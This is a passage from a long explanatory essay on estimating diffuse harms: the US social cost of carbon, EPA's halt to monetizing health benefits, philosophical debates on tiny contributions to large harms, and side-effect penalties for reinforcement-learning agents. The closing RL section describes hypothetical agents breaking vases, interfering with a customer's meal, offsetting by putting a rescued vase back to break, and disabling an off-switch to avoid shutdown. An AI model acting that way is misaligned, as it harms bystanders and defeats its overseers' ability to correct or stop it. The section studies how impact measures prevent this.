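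In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4. EPA kept the same models but tried to count only damage inside the United States, and it used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 3%, excluding damage abroad cut the figure from $50 to $7, a factor of about seven. Raising the rate to 7% cut it again to about $1. That is another factor of roughly seven, though rounding to whole dollars means it could be anywhere from four to fifteen. The present value of a loss a century away is 45 times smaller at 7% than at 3%. The social cost of carbon fell less than that because some of the harm comes within a few decades.

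President Biden re-established the group in January 2021, and a month later it restored the old estimates, adjusted for inflation. At a 3% discount rate, the estimate rose from $7 to $51 because the group again counted damage to the rest of the world, not because of new science or a change in discounting.

Both the $51 and $190 figures count damage worldwide, so the increase came from lower discount rates and new models. The working group had also published a figure of $76 at a 2.5% rate, so their effects can be separated. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% with the old models raises the figure from $51 to $76, a factor of about 1.5. Switching to the new models at 2.5% raises it to $120, a factor of about 1.6, which includes the effect of letting the rate decline over time. Lowering the rate again to 2% raises it to $190, another factor of about 1.6. Together, the two rate reductions account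 for a factor of about 2.4.

Whether to count harm to foreigners depends partly on what a national government is for. Circular A-4 told agencies to focus on citizens and residents, and voters may reasonably expect that. EPA answered that harm abroad also affects the United States. When floods in Thailand stopped factories in 2011, the American disk-drive maker Western Digital lost $199 million, and at least two carmakers had to halt or cut production in the United States. EPA also acknowledged that the models behind the $7 missed many effects of this kind, so some of the sevenfold drop came from leaving out harm to Americans. Counting only domestic harm was also inconsistent, because agencies include the full cost of complying with a rule even when foreign owners or customers end up paying it.

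The other argument for a global count is that countries can all be better off if each of them uses one. Imagine seven equal countries, each of which suffers $7 of damage from every tonne, whoever emits it. A country that counts only its own losses would reject a measure that cuts one tonne for $30, because it would avoid only $7 of damage. If all seven adopt the measure, each pays $30 and avoids $49 of damage. A country that counts the world's losses can't force the others to do the same, but it gives them a reason to.

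The size of the American share is still uncertain in newer models. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) puts the cost to the U.S. alone of a tonne released in 2030 at between $10 and $65, at a 2% discount rate. EPA's global figure for the same year and rate is $230, so counting only U.S. damage understates the total by a factor of 3.5 to 23.

President Trump disbanded the group a second time in January 2025. In May, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). Clark wrote that even if a court ruling obliges an agency to count emissions in tonnes, the agency should not convert them into dollars. His reason was uncertainty about, among other things, future growth, future population, the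 right discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Climate scientists do not seriously doubt that they are. The other uncertainties are real, and the earlier estimates dealt with them by using several discount rates and, in 2023, thousands of simulated futures.

This latest change can't be divided between scope and discounting, because it removes the damage figure entirely. Bilal and Känzig cite an estimate that measures to cut emissions cost about $80 a tonne on average. A measure at that cost is easily justified if the damage is valued at $190 a tonne, but not at $51, $7 or $1. If the damage has no dollar value, an official who counts only dollars will reject the measure, just as if the damage were zero.

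### From $185 to $1,207

EPA's $190 was in line with outside research. A year earlier, a team led from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, had estimated $185 in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022). EPA later used the team's model as one of its three sources for damages. Heat deaths, priced with the value of a statistical life, make up about half of the $185, and lost harvests make up most of the rest. Even with the discount rate fixed at 2%, 90% of the simulated results span a wide range, from $44 to $413.

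Bilal and Känzig put the cost of one tonne at $1,207, with a 95% confidence interval from $399 to $2,015. Their estimate is higher than those of earlier economists because they attribute more damage to each degree of warming, not because they discount less or count more people.

Most earlier studies compared countries. If Spain has an unusually hot year and Norway doesn't, the difference in how their economies perform helps measure the effect of heat. To keep recessions and oil shocks out of the comparison, economists subtract whatever happened to all countries in the same year. But that also removes any harm a warmer planet does to all of them at once.

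Bilal and Känzig looked for this shared harm by identifying years when the average global temperature, oceans included, departed from its trend, and following world output over the next ten years. In data for 173 countries since 1960, a 1°C jump is followed by a fall in output that reaches 14% after six years. Because the jump partly fades, a permanent 1°C rise would reduce output by more, at least 20%, compared with no more than 3% in earlier work. The same procedure gives a social cost of carbon of $149 with local temperatures and eight times as much with global temperature. They attribute the gap to droughts, storms, extreme heat and heavy rain, which depend more on the state of the oceans than on the weather in any one country. These extremes account for about half of the effect they found.

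The result implies that world output per person would be about 25% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. The researchers argue that nobody noticed the loss because it came in small yearly steps, hidden by the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. That is possible, but it also means that few other observations can confirm the estimate.

Their estimate has also changed, from $1,056 in the first draft (Harvard Gazette, 2024) to $1,367 in a draft from November 2024. The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* objected that the first figure lay outside the range of earlier estimates. That is weak evidence of a mistake, since many earlier estimates use the country-by-country method that Bilal and Känzig say misses the harm.

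Curtin and Burgess, in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, criticize the method itself. The unusually warm years in the data often come from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that also shifts rain and wind around the world. Bilal and Känzig have to assume that a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño does the same damage as a tenth of a degree from emissions, which may well be false. In a summary of the paper, Curtin says that the results from the 173-country data change depending on how El Niño is treated. Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. The results from their longer dataset, which starts in 1860, are more robust, but it covers only 43 countries and omits many of the most vulnerable.

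The same critics found problems in the older, country-by-country work. Removing six observations out of more than 6,000 from one well-known study weakened its estimated effect by about a quarter. Some of these observations were economic booms or collapses that happened to fall in hot or cold years. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke concludes that matching a temperature index to GDP cannot give meaningful results. He also notes that in December 2025 *Nature* retracted a prominent study whose damage estimates fell sharply without the data from Uzbekistan.

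None of this shows that the damage is small. Jabusch says so in response to readers who drew that conclusion from Curtin and Burgess, and Curtin says outright that they are not calling climate change harmless. If historical data can't support the $1,207 estimate, they can't support a low one either. Even the $1,207 leaves out deaths, the largest item in Rennert and colleagues' total, because GDP doesn't count most of what people lose when someone dies.

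For many decisions the dispute doesn't matter. If the government counts harm to the whole world, a measure that costs $80 a tonne is worthwhile whether a tonne does $149 of damage or $1,207. If it counts only harm to Americans, the answer depends on which estimate is right. Conventional estimates put the American share below $80 a tonne, but Bilal and Känzig's first draft put it at $211, enough to justify the measure even if the government ignored harm abroad.

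### A harm without a number

EPA has stopped pricing the harm from some other pollutants as well as carbon dioxide. In its analysis of a new rule for gas-burning turbines in power stations, released on 12 January 2026, the agency announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. These particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and get deep into the lungs. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) links long-term exposure to the two pollutants with asthma, heart and lung disease and early death. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the same wording will go into the analysis of every proposal from EPA's air office.

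EPA does not deny the harm, and *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". The agency argues that its past analyses conveyed false precision by giving single figures without ranges or warnings, and that the effects have become less certain as the air has become cleaner. This argument has some merit, since studies of dirtier air may be a poor guide to what the next small reduction will achieve. EPA says it will keep estimating emissions in tonnes and will return to dollar estimates once it has enough confidence in its models.

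Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that EPA's analysis now gives dollar figures only for the costs to industry. Those costs are uncertain too. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of what a rule will cost are often too high, yet EPA still estimates compliance costs in dollars. If uncertainty is a reason to remove the dollar figure for benefits, it is hard to see why the figure for costs should stay.

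The usual way to avoid false precision is to give a range. The news article *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that in 2024 EPA estimated health benefits of $27–92 million a year for an earlier version of the turbine rule. Suppose health was the only benefit. If such a rule cost $20 million a year, it would be worth having anywhere in that range, but leaving the benefit blank would make it look not worth having. If it cost $150 million, it would not be worth having anywhere in the range. The uncertainty would leave the decision open only if the cost were between $27 million and $92 million.

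EPA's officials can at least read the paragraph about health and give it some weight. A software gate can't do that unless someone has programmed it to handle missing values. If it skips the blank when it adds up the harms to third parties, it counts the missing harm as zero. An operator can prevent this by entering the low end of a plausible range, which is often high enough for the gate to hold the action, or by setting the gate to hold any action whose estimate contains a blank.

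## Whether a tiny contribution to a large harm counts

An estimate can also omit a harm because nobody can feel it. When the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes to two millionths of a cent per person, someone may conclude that the tonne harms no one. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether that conclusion follows, mostly using invented cases that keep the arithmetic simple.

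### The harmless torturers

The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every day, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their routine, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

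Each torturer could now reason that an act whose effects nobody can notice harms nobody, so pressing the button is not wrong. Parfit thinks this is a mistake in "moral mathematics". It is an aggregation error. If one turn adds a thousandth of the severe pain, a torturer who gives one turn to each of a thousand victims causes as much suffering as he did in the Bad Old Days, when he gave all thousand turns to one victim.

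That sum assumes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, which some people deny. But if it can't, each of the thousand turns leaves the victim no worse off than before, and the severe pain at the end is no worse than the mild pain at the start. To avoid that conclusion, one has to accept unnoticeable changes or say that a series of steps can make things worse even though no single step does.

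Parfit accepts that pain can worsen unnoticeably, but he also offers an explanation of the torturers' wrongdoing that doesn't depend on this. Each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as 500 turns would inflict, and the torturer presses his button once. He acts just as badly as before if the total suffering he adds is what makes his act wrong, but he does nothing wrong if the explanation is that he belongs to a group. Parfit leans towards condemning him, but recommends the group explanation because fewer people dispute it.

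For estimating stakes, the group explanation's drawback is that it gives no figure for the harm one member does. Dividing the group's total equally doesn't give the right one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, takes a case from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, though four people would have been enough. An equal share is five lives each, but if any one of the five had gone to save somebody else, all 25 would still have lived, and so would that other person. The equal share is the average effect of a contribution. The stakes of an action are the difference between acting and not acting, so they depend on the marginal effect, which is what changes if one person acts differently and everybody else does the same as before, and which is zero in this case.

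### A 1 in 25 chance

Kagan argues that an act can have a large expected effect even when it will almost certainly change nothing. His example is a shopper at a butcher's counter, and he assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher does not react to each sale, but he orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. So 24 purchases out of 25 make no difference, and one leads a farm to raise 25 more chickens. A shopper who cannot tell which kind of purchase this is should expect to add

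$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1 \text{ chicken}.$$

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect. With crates of 100, the chance would be a quarter as large, but the order would be four times as big.

Kagan then corrects a detail. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 chickens sell, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two for 66 as well, so even the 50th buyer made no difference. If 150 sell, every buyer made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered five crates instead of six for 149. The chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25 as long as the shopper has no idea how close the total will be to a multiple of 25. Kagan also imagines a shopper who reliably learns that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The expected effect of that shopper's purchase is zero,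 and Kagan accepts that it does no harm.

Parfit had already warned against rounding small chances down to zero. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignored any component that had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, a catastrophe would happen about every ten days.

The argument also works without butchers or crates. Let *D*(*k*) be the total harm when *k* people act, and *P*(*k*) the chance that exactly *k* other people act. The expected marginal harm of one more act is

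$$m = \sum_k P(k)\,\big[D(k+1) - D(k)\big].$$

If the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1, every *P*(*k*) is 1/*n*. Each intermediate term then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$m = \frac{D(n) - D(0)}{n}.$$

That is the average harm, whether the harm rises smoothly, in a few big jumps or irregularly. Kagan's critics mostly dispute one of the argument's two assumptions. They argue either that *D* has no definite values or that the chances are not equal.

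### Harms with no sharp threshold

A butcher's order has a definite trigger, but nobody can identify the turn of the switch at which a victim's pain gets worse. Kagan argues that there must be one. A victim asked "Are you in pain?" would say no before any turns and yes after a thousand. The answers must change somewhere in between, even if the change is only from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to reporting it eleven times.

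In 2011, the philosopher Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan's argument that people's reports of their pain may not match what they feel. She also objected that he dismisses an ancient puzzle about vague words, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet adding enough of them does. She gave a further example that doesn't involve feelings, in which two poor communities have an equal claim to a supply of clean water. A fair division is a roughly equal one, so moving a few drops from one community to the other never seems to make the division less fair, though moving enough of them does.

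Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, answers that two pains can be too similar to tell apart without being equally bad. If every turn left the pain exactly as bad as before, the last state would be as bad as the first, and it isn't. So at least one turn makes the pain worse, whether or not anyone could find out which. The same reasoning applies to the fairness of the water. Richard Chappell, another defender of Kagan's conclusion, adds in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one, and the expected effect is much the same in both cases.

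Hedden admits one kind of exception. If successive switches alternate between burning pain and throbbing pain, each a little more intense than the last, there may be no exact way to weigh one kind against the other. Perhaps no step is then definitely worse than the one before, although the last is far worse than the first. The cancellation still helps, because a torturer who thinks that every number of other torturers is equally likely faces the same chances of all the intermediate outcomes whether he presses or not. Pressing only replaces a 1 in *n* chance of the best outcome with a 1 in *n* chance of the worst.

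So vagueness matters less to an estimate than it first seems. Even if it is unclear at what point the harm occurs, it is usually clear that a large harm has occurred by the end, and the average harm per contribution depends only on the start and end points.

### Slack in the supply chain

The more damaging objection is that a single purchase may be far less likely to cross a threshold than Kagan's reasoning implies. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who sells paper T-shirts from his basement. Richard prints 20,000 shirts at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest cheaply as fuel for a neighbour's stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, one purchase should have a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase, and so an expected effect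 of one shirt. But given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller.

A purchase triggers the larger print run only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell. The expected effect therefore depends on how much the buyer knows about sales. In each row below, every total within the range is equally likely.

| Other sales this month | Chance of exactly 18,000 | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 16,000 | 0 | 0 |
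| 10,000 to 20,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 17,500 to 18,500 | About 1 in 1,000 | 5 |

Richard's policy is the same in all three rows. Only the range of sales changes, and the effect of one shirt goes from nothing to five times what Kagan's reasoning suggests.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains resemble the first row. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog food makers, wholesalers keep a reserve, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford regardless of the latest price. Each link can absorb a small change before it reaches the farm.

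Hedden replies that slack moves the thresholds but doesn't remove them. A shopper who knows that buffers exist still doesn't know where the thresholds are or how many chickens other people will buy, and even an industry expert couldn't say. Hedden also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. A rancher may keep the same herd this year despite a lower price, but a fall in profits can lead some ranchers to invest in something else later. The expected effect also doesn't have to be close to one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to make the purchase wrong.

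*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites economists' estimate that when people buy an extra million chickens, farms raise about 760,000 more. The increase is less than a million because the extra demand raises the price, so some other customers buy less. Since the million purchases together have a large effect, if most of them individually have almost none, a few must have an enormous one.

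They answer two of Budolfson's points with small examples. Suppose one shop orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and another always orders a thousand more than it expects to sell. The second shop is wasteful, but one extra expected sale raises both shops' orders by one. Now suppose that only a tenth of changes in shops' orders reach the wholesaler, and only a tenth of those reach the farm. One purchase would then have a hundredth of its full effect, but so would a million purchases together, and the market data rule out losses on that scale.

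They also calculate how far a single purchase could fall below the average of 0.76. They assume that a well-informed buyer expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, give or take about 20 million. With that much uncertainty, the chance that the total falls within any particular band a million chickens wide is at most 4%. If an extra million purchases never add more than two million chickens, the most that an unlucky arrangement of thresholds can take off is 0.04 × 2, and

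$$0.76 - 0.08 = 0.68 \text{ chickens}.$$

Nefsky suggested that a farm produces as much as it can, and that if one butcher orders less, the distributor finds another customer. That is probably true of most farms. Isaacs and colleagues point to the few that are barely profitable, which might close sooner if prices fell slightly. One such farm can cause 40,000 birds to suffer each day it operates, so even a very small chance of making it close a day sooner is worth counting.

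Norcross published a version of the argument in 2004 and defended it against its critics in 2020, and Nye (2024) revisits it for voting, shopping and labour organising. But the two sides agree on more than it may seem. Budolfson has shown that knowing thresholds exist is not enough to work out the effect of a purchase, and Isaacs and colleagues agree. For American chickens, though, the evidence favours an effect nearer to 0.7 than to zero. The remaining disagreement is about facts, and the answer can differ between markets.

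### One person's emissions

Several writers have applied this reasoning to climate change. In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions are about one two-billionth of humanity's current and near-term total. If that total kills or seriously harms four billion people over the next thousand years, one American's share is two people. Nolt assumed the four billion rather than forecasting it, and he used the equal division that Kagan warned against. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the economist and philosopher John Broome estimated a much smaller harm from one person's lifetime emissions in a rich country, a little more than six months of healthy life lost in total across many victims.

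Bressler (2021) estimated how many additional deaths an extra tonne of carbon dioxide released in 2020 would cause by 2100. He did this by adding a formula for how many more people die as temperatures rise to Nordhaus's DICE model. He calls the result the mortality cost of carbon, which is measured in deaths rather than dollars. His central estimate is 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about what three and a half Americans emit in their lives. One American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes come to 0.29 deaths. That figure is the effect of adding a lifetime's worth of carbon dioxide to the air in 2020. State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, cautions that it does not mean each living American will kill 0.29 people.

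The estimate has a wide range, from one death per about 1,500 tonnes at the high end to a negative figure at the low end. A negative figure would mean that an extra tonne saves lives on balance, presumably because milder winters prevent more deaths than hotter summers cause. The calculation covers only temperature-related deaths, not those from floods, famines or wars, and it stops in 2100, so it probably underestimates the deaths per tonne. However, Scientific American's *Act on Climate Emergency Now to Prevent Millions of Deaths, Study Shows* reports that the 4,434 tonnes come from a scenario in which emissions keep growing. That growth probably makes each tonne deadlier.

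On Bressler's central estimate, a Sunday drive that emits 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide causes 0.0000045 deaths, or one for every 220,000 such drives. If each death shortens a life by ten years, the drive takes about 24 minutes of life from other people in total.

Budolfson doubts that a single drive has any such effect. The world emits about 1,300 tonnes a second, so if a drive pushes the atmosphere over a dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have done so about 16 millionths of a second later. Broome answered that the atmosphere is chaotic and that even a tiny delay can change where a storm strikes. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that such a change is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out in the calculation of expected harm. She thinks a better reply is that emissions may one day peak. If the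 peak coincides with a threshold, each earlier drive will have made a difference, though she considers this very unlikely.

It is very unlikely, but so is triggering an order for chickens, and the size of the harm can make up for that. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a drive not taken lowers the eventual total by 20 kilograms unless somebody else burns the fuel. Suppose that all the deaths come in jumps, with 226,000 people dying each time the total grows by another billion tonnes. Nobody knows where the total will stop. The drive then has a 1 in 50 billion chance of pushing it past one more jump, and its expected harm is

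$$\frac{226{,}000}{50 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0000045 \text{ deaths},$$

the same as if the deaths rose smoothly with every tonne.

Nefsky has another objection, which applies even if the arithmetic is right. She describes Ms. Lavish, who flies off for weekends, heats an indoor pool and drives her SUV along a scenic road most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and drives her grandmother's old car to the woods a few times a year. If one of Lavish's drives is wrong because of its expected harm, then a drive of Green's with the same emissions and the same pleasure is also wrong, which seems much too strict. This is a good reason not to decide what people owe one another by the expected harm of each act alone, but the estimates for the two drives should still be equal because their emissions are the same.

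### When the average is a fair guess

Someone who has to score single actions often knows only the total harm and the number of contributions. Dividing one by the other is reasonable when nobody can say how close the total is to a threshold, and when the range of likely totals is wide enough to take in many thresholds. Strictly, the cancellation gives the average over that range, not over every contribution ever made. If the number of others is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* − 1, then

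$$m = \frac{D(b) - D(a)}{b - a}.$$

This matters when each contribution does more damage than the one before. If harm grows with the square of total emissions, the next tonne does twice the average harm of all the tonnes so far. The overall average is also too low for anyone who knows that a threshold is close. Kagan imagines a warning light at the butcher's counter that turns yellow once 24 chickens have sold. A shopper who sees the yellow light and still buys a chicken triggers an order for 25 more, whereas the average purchase adds one.

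The average overstates the effect of one contribution when the total harm or benefit has already reached its limit. Parfit describes altruists who pour their water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. The cart holds a thousand pints, so adding another pint when it is full only makes it overflow. The average is also too high when someone has built in a safety margin. Hedden admits that not knowing the thresholds doesn't help Kagan's argument if the person in charge sets them far from the expected demand. A driver who doesn't know a bridge's maximum load or today's traffic can still be confident that one more car won't bring it down, because engineers chose the limit with heavy traffic in mind.

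Other people's reactions can also reduce the effect. If one driver refuses to deliver a load of coal, the company may simply send another. In *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023), Nikhil Venkatesh argues that some acts make no difference, however much harm they seem to do, because a similar act would have taken their place. An estimate that ignores the replacement uses the wrong baseline. But replacement is often only partial. When people buy an extra million chickens, for example, farms still raise 760,000 more. Anyone who excuses an act on the grounds that somebody else would have done it needs to estimate how likely that is.

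Splitting up the shop's message left each batch with a small expected harm. Where there is a threshold, each part can have an expected harm of zero even though the whole has a large effect. Suppose one of Richard's customers places 4,100 separate one-shirt orders in a month when other people buy between 14,000 and 16,000 shirts. Someone who saw only one of those orders and expected a normal month would predict no effect on the next print run. Together, the orders are certain to take sales past 18,000, so Richard prints 5,000 more shirts. Parfit would have us ask both what an act will change and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The second question is useful here even to people who reject his answer about the lone torturer.

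## Penalties for side effects in reinforcement learning

The designer of an AI agent often can't name in advance the harms it might cause, whereas burns, warming and the suffering of chickens had all been named before anyone tried to add them up. A robot's maker can reward it for carrying a box across a room, but can't list everything in the room that it should leave alone. From about 2016, researchers proposed penalizing an agent for changing the world more than its task required, in the hope of preventing harms that nobody had thought of. A formula that sets this penalty is called an impact measure.

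Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the standard example. An agent earns reward for getting from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the agent walks straight through it. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty at every step, which leaves the agent with

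$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a state is a full description of the world at one moment, including the agent's own position. The function *d* measures how far the agent's actual state differs from the baseline state *s′*, and *β* sets how heavily to penalise that difference. Going round the vase takes only a little longer, so a small penalty is enough to make the agent avoid breaking it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and it will do so despite the penalty if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

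This has the same parts as the formula for *H*. The baseline corresponds to the second sum, the harm that would have happened anyway, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. But *d* replaces the list of affected parties and their losses with a general measure of change.

### Relative reachability

A simple method penalizes an agent whenever it can't return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They also describe a small world in which a box blocks the agent's way. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting position. The penalty is therefore the same whether the agent moves the box to a spot where it can still slide or wedges it permanently in a corner.

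Their own measure, relative reachability, looks at every state instead of one. If the agent needs at least *N* steps to get from state *x* to state *y*, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is $\gamma^N$, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. (This is the simple case in which actions have certain results.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set *S*:

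$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

The "max" means that a state which has become easier to reach doesn't cancel out one which has become harder.

A room with six squares is small enough to work out by hand.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| A | B | C |

The agent moves one square at a time, not diagonally, and breaks the vase if it steps on the vase's square. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. The direct route takes two steps, for a total of 8, while the route through A, B and C takes four, for a total of 6. Without a penalty for side effects, the agent therefore takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

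There are 11 possible states. The agent can be on any of six squares if the vase is broken, but on only five if it is intact. To keep things simple, set *γ* to 1, so that a state counts as fully reachable however long it takes to get there. At the start, the agent can reach all 11 states. Once the vase is broken it can reach only six, so

$$d_{RR} = \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45.$$

The longer route has a penalty of zero. If the penalty is applied once, when the vase breaks, the agent will take the longer route as long as 0.45*β* is more than the 2 points that route loses, so *β* must be above about 4.4.

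This measure does charge more for more damage, but with *γ* at 1 the charge levels off very quickly. Suppose a hundred vases stand along the walls of a large room. Every combination of broken and intact vases is a different state. Breaking one vase puts half of the combinations out of reach, breaking a second removes half of the rest, and after *k* vases the penalty is

$$d_{RR} = 1 - \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

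The penalty for breaking all hundred is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one. If each vase belongs to a different household, this aggregation error makes the total about 50 times lower than it would be if each household's loss were counted in full. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, which could reduce the error, but somebody has to choose the weights.

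### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) looks at goals instead of states. A designer who has given an agent the wrong goal wants to be able to correct it later, but the correction is no use if the agent has already wrecked the equipment. The designer doesn't yet know what the right goal is, but damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with any goal that requires a clean floor. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

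Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each goal *i*, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

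and the agent receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals, and *λ* plays the part of *β*.

In the six-square example, suppose the two auxiliary goals are to stand on B while the vase is intact and to stand on C. Each is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every step the agent needs, including the current one. At the start, the agent has these options.

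| Action | B with vase intact | C | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| Move down to A | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.154 | 0.111 |
| Step through the vase | 0 | 0.729 | 0.802 | 0.579 |

Repeating the calculation at each step gives a total of 0.690 for the direct route and 0.427 for the route round the vase. If we ignore any discounting of the main reward, the agent compares 8 − 0.690*λ* with 6 − 0.427*λ*, and with the 0 it gets for staying where it is. If *λ* is below about 7.6, it breaks the vase. Between 7.6 and 14 it goes round, and above 14 it never leaves the start.

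A designer has to find that middle range. Starting with *λ* at 15 and lowering it in steps of 8 would lead straight from an agent that does nothing to one that breaks the vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that any fixed step size can skip the useful range, which can be very small.

Moving to A harms nothing but is penalised because it brings both auxiliary goals closer. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses so that the agent will let people switch it off. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do, and this would carry no penalty if only losses counted. However, penalising gains also penalises the agent for making things better. A later method, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through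 Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), penalises only negative changes.

### Compared with what?

Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each of them can make an agent misbehave in its own way.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem when this isn't so with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, every state in which the dish exists is out of reach. The measure penalizes this loss whether the agent or the customer caused it, so the agent avoids the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which interferes with a third party's meal.

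The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. If a customer would have eaten the sushi on a conveyor belt anyway, the agent has no reason to interfere. But the baseline causes a problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

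Stepwise inaction compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But this method can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a safe vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it is about to fall, doing nothing would also let it break, so the agent is not penalized for the breakage.

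Turner and colleagues give an example in which this mistake can be measured. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch now, it can earn 1/(1 − *γ*) in total, which is 250 at their value of 0.996. If it waits, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so it loses only 1. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would make it 250. The remedy is to simulate both futures for several more steps, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare them.

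Even with these simulations, stepwise inaction can go wrong. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna et al. imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Offsetting would be good here, and they argue that it would be in many other cases too. Lindner et al. build on this example and suggest that an agent should be free to undo the steps it took toward its goal, such as opening a door, but not the goal's intended result, such as a rescued vase. Telling these apart requires a causal model, and they know of no baseline that does it in general.

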